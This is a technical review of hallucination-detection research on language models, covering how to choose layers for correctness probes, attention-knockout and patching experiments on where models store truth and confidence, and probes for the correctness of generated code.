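*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* proposes four reasons why an intermediate layer might be best, and turns each into a rule for choosing one:

| Hypothesis | Measure | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate layers hold rich and varied semantic information | RankMe | Highest value |
| Some layers hold features suited to the task | Validation loss, relative gradient norm or signal-to-noise ratio | Lowest loss, or highest value of the other two |
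| Intermediate layers compress redundant information | Curvature | Lowest value |
| Intermediate layers have a high effective capacity for information | Intrinsic dimension | Highest value |

RankMe estimates how many directions the hidden states vary in. If they vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, its value is 3. Curvature is the average angle by which the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next.

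The remaining measures for task features require training a probe. Validation loss is the probe's error on labelled answers it was not trained on. The relative gradient norm is the size of the next training adjustment relative to the size of the probe's weights, and the signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistent those adjustments are.

A rule's success or failure at picking layers tests the underlying hypothesis only indirectly. Intermediate layers could be rich in meaning even if RankMe is a poor way to find the best one, because RankMe also measures variation unrelated to correctness. The hypotheses about variety and compression are in tension, although a layer could discard details of wording while keeping many distinctions of meaning. Validation loss measures how well a probe works at a layer but doesn't explain why.

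### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to locate each point in the set. Points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each of them. Similarly, hidden states with 4,096 numbers may lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions.

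The paper estimates this with the two-nearest-neighbour method. Each reply supplies one hidden state, always from the same layer and the same kind of token. For each hidden state, the method finds the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, then takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are spread fairly evenly within each small neighbourhood, the share of ratios at or below μ should be

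F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d),

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The method chooses the d that best fits the observed ratios.

Suppose four hidden states have ratios of 1.15, 1.41, 2.00 and 3.10. A quarter of the ratios are at or below 1.15, half at or below 1.41, and three quarters at or below 2.00. With d = 2, the formula gives 24%, 50% and 75%, so the intrinsic dimension is about 2. The fit leaves out the largest ratio because all four ratios are at or below it, and the formula never reaches 100%. If the three lowest ratios were 1.03, 1.07 and 1.15, the best-fitting d would be about 10. Ratios are closer to 1 in higher dimensions because space grows so quickly with distance that the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first.

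The calculation of intrinsic dimension uses no information about which answers are right. A layer can have a high intrinsic dimension because its hidden states differ in topic, wording or style, so the layer where dimension peaks may not be the one where the correctness signal is strongest.

### Choosing the first effective peak

When the researchers plotted intrinsic dimension against depth, they often saw one peak in the intermediate layers and another, usually higher, near the output. They suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning and that the later one appears because details of wording return as the model gets closer to predicting a token. Their rule therefore takes the first peak, ignoring small early bumps.

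The rule lists every layer whose intrinsic dimension is higher than that of both neighbours, then checks them from the earliest to the latest. It discards a peak if the dimension rises without interruption over the following layers, up to a window of w layers, and ends above the peak. It chooses the earliest peak that survives, or the earliest of all if none does. Here is an invented example with w = 3:

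| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 16 | 18 | 17 |

The dimension peaks at layers 2, 6 and 11. The rule discards layer 2 because the dimension climbs from 9 to 13 over the next three layers and ends above 10. It keeps layer 6 because the values after it fall, and stops there. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would have selected layer 11.

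With Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe at the first effective peak performed better than one at the layer with the highest dimension. The AUROC was 0.80 compared with 0.70 on HotpotQA, and 0.85 compared with 0.79 on TriviaQA.

The researchers used w = 7 for most models and w = 3 for the smallest. A longer window makes the rule less likely to discard a peak, because the rise after the peak must continue longer without a dip for the rule to discard it. They report that changing w had little effect on the results, except on TriviaQA after shortening replies to the first sentence, where larger values worked better.

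To support their interpretation of the first peak, they also trained linear probes on three general language tasks, using the chosen layer of Llama 3.1 8B and the three layers on either side. On news topics, scores stayed between 0.983 and 0.984. On spotting sentences with a randomly replaced word, the chosen layer beat the next best by only 0.0026. On sorting Wikipedia entries into 14 categories, the layer before the chosen one was slightly better, and scores fell from 0.84 to 0.77 over the three layers after it. These results are compatible with a peak in abstract meaning, but the idea that the later peak reflects wording remains untested.

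### Scores on questions and summaries

The table below gives mean AUROCs for probes on the last generated token. The question-answering scores are averages over five datasets, and the summarization scores over CNN/Daily Mail and HaluEval. Llama is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Mistral is Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama: questions | Mistral: questions | Llama: summaries | Mistral: summaries |
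|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

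A bad choice of layer hurts performance. On questions, the best and worst rules for choosing a layer differ by about 0.12 for Llama and 0.11 for Mistral. Yet the first-peak rule has almost no advantage over validation loss, the usual way to choose a layer. For Llama, the difference of 0.0003 is meaningless and results from larger differences that cancel out. Validation loss was better by 0.035 on TriviaQA, while the first-peak rule was better by 0.021 on SQuAD and 0.013 on HotpotQA.

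Results for the other three models are just as close. The first-peak rule was ahead by 0.004 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by less than 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B, and behind by 0.004 for Llama 3.2 1B. When the researchers probed the end of the first sentence instead, the rule was ahead for all five models, but by at most 0.006.

Selecting a layer by intrinsic dimension also saves little time. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, calculating intrinsic dimension for all 32 layers of Llama took about 10 seconds per dataset, while training the probes and measuring their validation loss took about 30 seconds. These measurements suggest that evaluating every layer is practical, although the paper argues that it requires too much computation. Developers need labelled answers to train the final probe anyway, so avoiding labels during layer selection brings little benefit.

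The rule compares better with validation loss on summaries, where it leads by 0.017 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral. The lead for Mistral is large on both datasets (0.781 against 0.729 on HaluEval and 0.761 against 0.694 on CNN/Daily Mail). Validation loss may be a less reliable guide here because it also depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, which doesn't affect AUROC. Noise in the labels could also contribute, since an automatic system decided which summaries were faithful. Neither explains why intrinsic dimension should do better, and two models and two datasets are too few to show that it generally would.

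Even Mistral's best score on summaries is well below its average score on questions. The Llama scores of about 0.6 are only modestly better than guessing, whichever rule is used to choose the layer. A summary contains several claims, so its last token may be a poor place to look for an error in one of them.

The scores of neighbouring layers show how much weight to put on a single best layer. On TriviaQA, linear probes at the chosen layer of Llama 3.1 8B and the three layers on either side scored between 0.847 and 0.856. On PsiLoQA, another set of questions with supporting passages, the chosen layer scored 0.885, the next layer 0.792 and the one after that 0.856. Hidden states usually change gradually with depth, so a drop and recovery of this size probably reflects how the probes were fitted more than what the model encodes. Retraining the probes on different samples would show which peaks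 are stable.

### Combining several layers

A detector can also use several layers at once, which makes the choice of a single layer less important. The reported gains vary widely:

- *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* averaged the predictions of probes on several good layers. This beat the best single layer in all nine combinations tested, by 0.0004 to 0.0086 AUROC.
- *PARALLAX* used layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Together they scored 0.017 higher than any one of them.
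- *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports gains of 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer.
- Badu reports an increase from 0.668 to 0.755 on TruthfulQA.

Averaging helps only to the extent that the layers make different errors. Suppose five probes each have an AUROC of 0.90, and their noise is normal with correlation ρ between any two. Averaging their scores multiplies the noise variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/5, which raises the AUROC to about 0.91 when ρ = 0.9 and to 0.95 when ρ = 0.5. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports small gains, as one would expect from highly correlated layers, and the layers it combined were often adjacent. For a Qwen model on one dataset, it combined layers 17 to 21, each of which scored above 0.93 on its own.

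Larger gains may come from other parts of the detector. Badu's method measures how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next, combines the layers with an attention mechanism, tracks changes between tokens and averages its scores over the whole reply. A network of matching size that used only the last layer reached 0.664, so the detector's size doesn't explain the gain. Information from other tokens might explain it. The estimate is also imprecise because the test set had only about 120 questions.

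A detector that uses more layers can also overfit its training data more easily. A linear probe on the concatenated hidden states of four layers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 16,384 weights, more than the number of labelled answers in most of these studies. Training a separate probe on each layer and averaging the predictions avoids fitting all those weights together, so it's probably safer when labelled answers are scarce.

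## Intervening on attention and activations around the answer

Researchers block attention between tokens or alter hidden states to test where a correctness signal comes from and whether the model uses it, since probing alone can't show either. If a probe's prediction changes, the probe depended on what was blocked or altered, and if the model's own output changes, the model was using it.

These experiments find strong effects at the end of the answer and at the token after it, mostly in intermediate layers, where probes also tend to do well. Their evidence about correctness is less direct, because most of them measure a model's stated confidence or the label it gives a statement, and either can be wrong.

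### Patching true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They gave Llama 2 models a prompt containing two sample statements labelled "TRUE" and "FALSE", followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Finally, they repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the model moved towards "TRUE".

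In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacements had a large effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the replacement in effect changes the statement. The second was the end of the prompt, where the hidden state already encodes the label the model is about to write. The third was the last word of the statement and its full stop. These tokens are identical in both prompts, so their hidden states can differ only because of information from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark infer that these hidden states store whether the statement is true.

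The 7-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 70-billion-parameter model stored information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so where a model stores the information can depend on the subject of the statement.

Patching alone doesn't prove that the full stop stores truth. It might store the name "Toronto", which the model compares with "Canada" later. For a more specific test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and used them to alter the hidden states at the end of statements about Spanish words. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and calculated

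effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). An effect of 0 means that the labels did not change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the confidence it normally has for true ones.

The effect depended heavily on the method used to find the direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from logistic regression had an effect of 0.13, while the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements had an effect of 0.77. Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe can be accurate while using a direction that has little influence on the model. In the largest model, the two effects were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

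Truth is also easy to confuse with plausibility. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, the largest model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. The models therefore encode something beyond the plausibility of the text.

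The intervention supports that conclusion less strongly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average-difference direction from the control text had an effect of 0.70, nearly as large as the 0.77 for the direction from statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones (the correlation between truth and log probability is 0.95).

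Later work suggests why models encode truth at all. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of later tokens. Azaria and Mitchell had proposed this mechanism, but a toy model can't show how much it contributes in a large one.

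Marks and Tegmark gave models ready-made statements and asked for a truth label. Their experiment is evidence about how a model judges a claim in its prompt. A model could judge such claims well and still encode nothing about the errors in its own answers.

### Blocking attention to the question

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* tests how strongly probes on a reply depend on the question. It uses 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base, instruct and reasoning models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The questions come from TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Each dataset supplied 2,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing.

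The main method is attention knockout. The model processes the question and its finished reply with certain attention weights set to zero, so that no later token can take information directly from the exact question tokens, such as "capital" and "Connecticut". For a probe on layer k, these weights are set to zero in layers 1 to k. This changes the hidden states but not the words of the reply. The researchers then apply the original probe to the new hidden states.

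They call a reply question-anchored if the probe's prediction changes from right to wrong or vice versa, and answer-anchored if it stays the same. The probe's estimated probability shifted substantially in the first group and hardly at all in the second, whichever layer they probed. When they blocked randomly chosen question tokens instead, the changes were much smaller in both groups. The pattern was similar at the last token of the reply, the last exact answer token and the token just before the exact answer.

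Two more tests use the same groups. In the first, the researchers replaced the exact question tokens in correct replies with those of a randomly chosen question, so "Hartford" might follow a question about the capital of Texas. The probe's prediction flipped significantly more often for question-anchored replies than for answer-anchored ones, and more often than when the researchers replaced random tokens. The paper charts these flip rates but doesn't give exact figures.

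In the answer-only test, the researchers ran the model on the reply without the question. The probe's output again changed considerably for question-anchored replies and stayed nearly constant for the others.

Question-anchored replies were also right more often, and on PopQA they tended to concern more popular entities. The researchers conclude that models encode truthfulness in two ways, depending on whether they have the relevant knowledge. If they do, the signal relies on information flowing from the question to the answer; otherwise, it comes from patterns in the answer itself.

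### Whether the groups reflect two mechanisms

The experiments show that many of the probe's predictions depend on the question's key words. They give weaker support for two separate mechanisms, because replies are grouped by whether the prediction crosses a cut-off. Suppose that blocking the question raises the estimated chance of an error from 0.40 to 0.55 for one reply and from 0.55 to 0.95 for another. With a cut-off at 0.5, the first reply is question-anchored and the second is answer-anchored, although the second estimate changed more. A large average shift in the first group is therefore partly due to how the group is defined. The near-zero shift in the second group is more informative, but a group average doesn't show whether many cases are intermediate.

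One piece of the paper's evidence for two groups doesn't use the cut-off. The paper calculates a saliency score by multiplying the attention from the answer to the question by the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to that attention. A high score means a small change in attention would strongly affect the loss. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher.

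The probe's confidence may be a simpler explanation for the cluster near zero. The gradient of the loss used here contains the factor p − z, where p is the predicted probability of an error and z is 1 if the reply is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a wrong reply, the size of this factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and fifty times as large when p is 0.5. Replies that the probe classifies correctly and confidently will therefore have low saliency even if the prediction depends entirely on the question.

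The links with accuracy and popularity could also arise from a single mechanism. For example, if 400 of 1,000 replies are right and a probe classifies 80% of right replies and 80% of wrong ones correctly, it predicts "right" for 320 right replies and 120 wrong ones. If the probe classified every answer as wrong without the question, only those 440 predictions would flip. The question-anchored group would then be 73% right (320 of 440), and the answer-anchored group 14% right (80 of 560). Because models are more often right about popular entities, these entities would also be more common in the question-anchored group.

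The block's real effect is probably less uniform, but any tendency towards "wrong" would produce a difference in the same direction. One way to test this would be to compare the groups separately among replies that the probe first classified as right and among those it first classified as wrong.

The same explanation covers the finding that probes on the unaltered hidden states could predict which group a reply belonged to, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers describe this as self-awareness, but if group membership largely follows from the original probe's prediction, a second probe can succeed by learning much the same thing as the first.

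Correctness may still be predictable without the question for several reasons. The answer may look plausible or implausible by itself, and this shortcut may also have raised Orgad and colleagues' scores. The reply may also repeat the question, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford," which a model can evaluate without seeing the question. In the paper's example, the reply to a question about South Carolina's capital gives Columbia as the answer and then mentions the state's name twice, so a probe at the last token can still connect the city to the state.

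The results at the token before the exact answer are the hardest to reconcile with the paper's account, because a hidden state there can't contain anything from the answer tokens that follow. If the probe still predicts correctness at this position with the block in place, the prediction must depend on other words in the question, the opening of the reply or a general tendency of the probe.

The results of replacing the question support the plausibility reading. When the new question is about Texas, "Hartford" is wrong, so a probe that tracked correctness should change its prediction. When the prediction stays the same, it doesn't reflect whether the answer fits the question. The answer-anchored group may therefore consist largely of replies on which the probe relies on shortcuts.

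### Using the two groups to improve detection

The paper uses the groups to build two detectors. The first, Mixture-of-Probes, trains one probe on question-anchored replies and another on answer-anchored replies, then weights their predictions by the estimated chance that a reply belongs to each group. The second, Pathway Reweighting, adjusts the attention from the exact answer tokens to the exact question tokens before probing. It multiplies each of these attention weights by 1 + s, where

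s = π × a − (1 − π) × b.

Here π is the estimated chance that the reply is question-anchored, and a and b are positive numbers that the detector learns. Attention to the question therefore increases when the reply is probably question-anchored and decreases when it is probably answer-anchored. These changes apply only during detection, so they don't affect what the model writes.

The table gives mean AUROCs for the six base models. The ordinary probe uses the last exact answer token at the best layer. The column for two ordinary probes comes from a version of Mixture-of-Probes that doesn't specialise its probes by group.

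| Dataset | Ordinary probe | Two ordinary probes | Mixture-of-Probes | Pathway Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.940 |
| TriviaQA | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.870 | 0.895 |
| Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.769 | 0.810 |

Across all four datasets, Mixture-of-Probes gained 0.03 and Pathway Reweighting gained 0.05. Pathway Reweighting beat the ordinary probe in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.02 to 0.12. Simply combining two probes gained less than 0.01, so dividing the replies into groups seems to help.

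However, the division could be useful without corresponding to two mechanisms. Pathway Reweighting also trains extra parameters in every layer together with its probe, so some of its advantage may come from greater flexibility. Comparing it with a version that learned the same adjustments without the group estimate would show how much the grouping contributes.

### Testing how a model reports its confidence

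Attention knockout in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* changes the prediction of an external probe, so it can't show that the model itself uses the signal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, measured the model's own output instead. They studied Gemma 3 27B, an open 62-layer model from Google DeepMind, mainly on TriviaQA.

Gemma first answered each question. A second prompt contained the question and Gemma's answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" with a colon. The colon is the reporting token, because the model wrote its rating immediately after it. The line break is the post-answer token. It comes before any mention of confidence, so its hidden states can't reflect the request for a rating.

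This order allows a test of two hypotheses. If the model evaluates its answer only when it has to report a confidence rating, altering the line break should have no specific effect on the rating. If the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete and stores the result, altering the line break should change the rating. The change should also work at an earlier layer than altering the reporting token, because the information has to pass from the line break to that token.

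Steering adds a direction to a hidden state. To find a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the 25 answers with the lowest ratings from that of the 25 with the highest. They used only right answers, so the two sets differed in confidence but not in correctness. They scaled the direction to 3% of the typical size of the hidden state and added or subtracted two or five times that amount.

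Adding the direction raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The effect was greatest in layers 21–25 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the reporting token. Steering also worked at the last answer token, but not at the colon just before the answer, the first answer token or the token after the line break. The difference between the first and last answer tokens makes sense if the model needs the complete answer to evaluate it.

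**Patching.** Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model no longer had access to its answer. On questions with high initial ratings, confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored one original hidden state at a time and measured

recovery = (patched confidence − corrupted confidence) / (original confidence − corrupted confidence).

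Restoring the line break worked best at layer 25, where it recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, a rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.27. Restoring the token after the line break recovered nothing. Restoring the reporting token recovered almost all of the lost confidence after layer 30, which is unsurprising because the model produces the rating from that token's final hidden state.

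The line break therefore carries enough information to raise the rating, but far too little to restore it fully. One reason the recovery is incomplete is that the answer tokens stay corrupted throughout the experiment. Later tokens still take information from them, and so does the line break in the layers after the restored one.

**Ablation.** To test whether the model needs a hidden state, the researchers replaced it with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers, which removes information specific to the current answer. Ablating the line break partly disrupted the rating, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the reporting token had an effect after layer 30, and ablating the token after the line break had no effect.

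A hidden state at the line break might affect the rating because it contains the words of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore transferred hidden states between different questions. Replacing a confident answer's line-break state with an unconfident answer's lowered the rating, and the opposite transfer raised it. These effects were larger than those of swaps between answers with similar confidence, and peaked at layer 26.

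The researchers matched the questions and answers for length. The swap makes it unlikely that the line break holds only the content of a particular answer. It could still hold something correlated with confidence, such as how obscure the question is, since the unconfident answers presumably came from harder questions.

All these methods might push the model into unnatural states. The researchers report that the altered hidden states stayed within the range of normal variation, but at the stronger setting, steering at the line break gave cosine similarities to the originals of 0.992 and 0.994, below the fifth percentile of natural variation (0.998). The control token provides a better defence. Steering altered this token, which follows the line break, by about as much but had no effect on the rating, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

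### Tracing confidence from the answer to the report

The researchers then used attention knockout to find the route information takes between these tokens. The next table shows how often blocking attention across all layers changed the first token of Gemma's rating. In the rows with an exception, only the line break could still attend to the answer.

| Blocked attention | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
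| From the reporting token to the question and answer | About 10% |
| From the reporting token to the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
| From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, except from the line break | 20% |
| From all later tokens to all answer tokens | 70% |
| The same, except from the line break | 40% |

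Blocking access to the last answer token changed half of the ratings, so that token is an important source of the rating. When the line break was allowed to attend to it, 20% of the ratings changed, which shows that the line break can pass on much of the information.

Blocking only the connection from the reporting token to the line break had no effect, probably because information can pass through the more than one hundred prompt tokens between them. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking this connection changed about 21% of ratings, and the effect peaked in layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with a peak in layers 22–28. The control changed about 10%, so each connection accounts for roughly one rating in ten. The order of the layers suggests that the information passes from the answer to the line break and then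 to the reporting token.

These results show that the reporting token doesn't need to read the question and answer directly. Kumaran and colleagues say they also rule out evaluation at the moment of reporting, but the model may still evaluate the answer at the tokens between the line break and the reporting token. When only the line break could read the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed, so these other tokens seem to contribute. The researchers describe storage at the line break as the dominant route but not necessarily the only one.

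The main pattern also appeared with a rating from 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect there. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swaps at the line break affected the rating, but ablating the line break had no more effect than ablating the next token. Probes found about as much information about confidence at the end of the written reasoning as at the line break, so the model may have been able to use the information at the end of the reasoning instead.

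### Stated confidence and correctness

Gemma's confidence ratings predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.71. An intervention that changes the rating therefore changes something related to correctness but often different from it. This is clearest for the steering direction, which the researchers derived entirely from right answers, without comparing them with wrong ones.

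The hidden states at the line break contained much more information about the rating than the token probabilities did. Six summaries of the answer's log probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't simply convert the probability of its words into a rating.

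That extra information doesn't necessarily make the rating more accurate. The average log probability of the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the stated confidence. Ratings also varied with the wording of the task. When Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, the correlation between the ratings was 0.63. Some of the additional 38% may therefore be bias or a response to irrelevant features of the question.

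Steering also worked at the last answer token, but Kumaran and colleagues focus on the line break because the last answer token is part of the answer. Steering at that token may change the model's representation of the answer as well as a stored evaluation of it. Marks and Tegmark studied the full stop for a similar reason. At the last word of a statement, hidden states sometimes clustered by word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together regardless of whether they were true.

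The post-answer token is a sensible choice for isolating an evaluation of the answer, but that doesn't make it a better place for a detector, which can benefit from both the answer's content and any evaluation of it. In Orgad and colleagues' tests, probes did about equally well at the two tokens overall.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Judging whether an answer is right bears more directly on correctness than rating confidence in it. In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own trivia answers, asked whether each was correct and let it answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after the second attempt.

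The researchers measured how well it separated right from wrong answers with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers accepted),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In the 1,000 trials used for the interventions, it was 1.17, and it fell to 0.09 when the researchers corrupted the answer.

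Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 brought d′ back to 1.23, slightly above its original value. Restoring the line break at layer 30 brought it to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. The full recovery at the last answer token is probably weak evidence of a stored evaluation, because a patch at such an early layer may mainly restore the answer and let the model evaluate it again. The recovery at the line break is better evidence, since the line break isn't part of the answer.

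Ablation gave very different results. Removing the information at the line break had almost no effect on d′ at any layer, whereas ablating the last answer token at layer 22 reduced it to −0.21. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after ablating the last answer token alone and 0.31 after ablating both tokens. The two tokens seem to hold overlapping information at that layer, and the model doesn't need the line break as long as the last answer token is intact. So a null result from ablating one token is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that token.

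The researchers also compared signals for predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject. The average log probability was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while a probe at the line break reached 0.89. Gemma therefore seems to use information that its token probabilities don't capture when it judges wrong answers. But the probe predicts Gemma's judgement, and Gemma accepts most of its errors, so the probe's high AUROC doesn't mean that the hidden state reveals the errors Gemma accepts.

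A harder test was to predict whether a second attempt would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 which changes would produce a right answer. A combination of log probability, stated confidence and the strength of Gemma's judgement did no better than chance. The probe's signal is weak, but it reflects actual correctness rather than Gemma's assessment of its own answers.

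A model could detect some of its errors from low probability alone, because an answer with a probability of 0.3 can be the model's best candidate and still probably be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they argue that detecting errors requires an evaluation separate from the process that generated the answer, because greedy decoding always favours the chosen answer. The better evidence for a separate evaluation is that log probability does not predict which errors Gemma rejects.

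Models also appear to act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence lowered its rate of declining to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30–40. The steering direction came from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so steering may have influenced the choice to decline directly, as well as through a general sense of how likely the answer was to be right.

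### Comparing the interventions

Marks and Tegmark's statements differ in many ways from Gemma's answers, but in both cases a punctuation mark or line break just after the claim affects a later judgement of it. The layers are also at similar depths, a little over a third of the way through each model. Marks and Tegmark studied the full stop at layer 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and steering Gemma's confidence worked best at layers 21–25 of 62.

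The best layer for an intervention is a poor guide to the best layer for a probe, which can be much later. At Gemma's line break, for example, the additional information about stated confidence peaked at layer 40. The best layers can differ because steering must alter a hidden state before later tokens read from it, while a probe can detect the same information long after that.

The same applies to tokens. In both Gemma experiments, probes could predict confidence or acceptance from tokens after the line break even though patching those tokens had no effect. A detector can use these tokens because it only needs information that predicts correctness, but changing the model's behaviour requires intervening on a token that the model uses.

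The main gap between these studies is the role of the question. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal at the line break as a judgement of how well the answer fits the question, but they didn't separately block the line break's access to the question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* blocked access to the question but measured only a probe's response. Using the same knockout while asking a model to judge its own answer would show whether the model, like the probe, sometimes relies on the answer's plausibility without checking it against the question.

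## Code, reasoning chains and long texts

The experiments so far mostly used replies in which a few words contain the answer. A single wrong line can make a program fail, and a reasoning model may write and discard several answers before giving a final one. A long biography can mix dozens of true claims with a few false ones. In programs and chains of reasoning, probes still work well at the end of the answer, but they often work nearly as well on much earlier tokens. In long texts, researchers label each name or date separately, so the probe classifies one small claim at a time.

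### Positions in a program

Nearly every token of a program is an exact answer token under Orgad and colleagues' definition, because changing one operator can make the program fail. The definition therefore gives little help in choosing which token to probe. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) reports that the common choices for code are the last token and the average over all tokens in the reply.

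Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared four positions in four open-weight models from 2025. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem in two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic problems, while BigCodeBench requires the use of software libraries. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests. The positions came from an earlier study, *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025). Klassert trained probes made of decision trees on the final layer, after finding that small neural networks did about equally well. These are the mean AUROCs over the four models:

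| Position | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, instructions only | BigCodeBench, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the reply | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| First code token | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Last code token | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The highest score was 0.90, for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench at the last code token. That position was the best for all four models on LiveCodeBench, but it beat the last token of the reply by only 0.002 to 0.029. When the BigCodeBench prompts included examples, the last token of the reply was slightly better for all four models. The finding about exact answers therefore extends only weakly to code, where the end of the reply is about as good a position as the end of the code.

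The best token position also varies among older code models. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) reports that the last token was best for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, and the last code token was best for Code Llama. Early and middle layers worked best for the last token, and middle and final layers for the last code token. Klassert used only the final layer, so those scores don't show whether an intermediate layer would have been better.

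Klassert also left out replies that contained no program. These made up about half of Nemotron-3-Nano's LiveCodeBench replies, mostly because the model used up its token limit while reasoning. As with short answers, the scores apply only to replies that contain an answer to judge.

More elaborate ways of using the tokens did not consistently improve results. Combining the first and last tokens sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt. A recurrent network that processed the hidden states of every code token did worse than the best single token in seven of eight comparisons. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, Klassert also tried keeping only tokens where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. This gave an AUROC of 0.88, while keeping only the more predictable tokens gave 0.90, no better than the single last code token.

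The signal is also more spread out than in short factual replies. Klassert trained and tested probes on a token picked at random from the last part of the text. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, AUROC was 0.90 when the token came from the last 0.1% of the text, 0.85 when it came from the last 5%, and 0.82 when it could come from anywhere after the start of the code.

One possible reason is that much of what these probes detect is how likely the model is to solve the problem, which hidden states can reflect at every position. The first token comes before the program, yet on LiveCodeBench the mean gain over guessing there is already about five sixths of the gain at the last code token.

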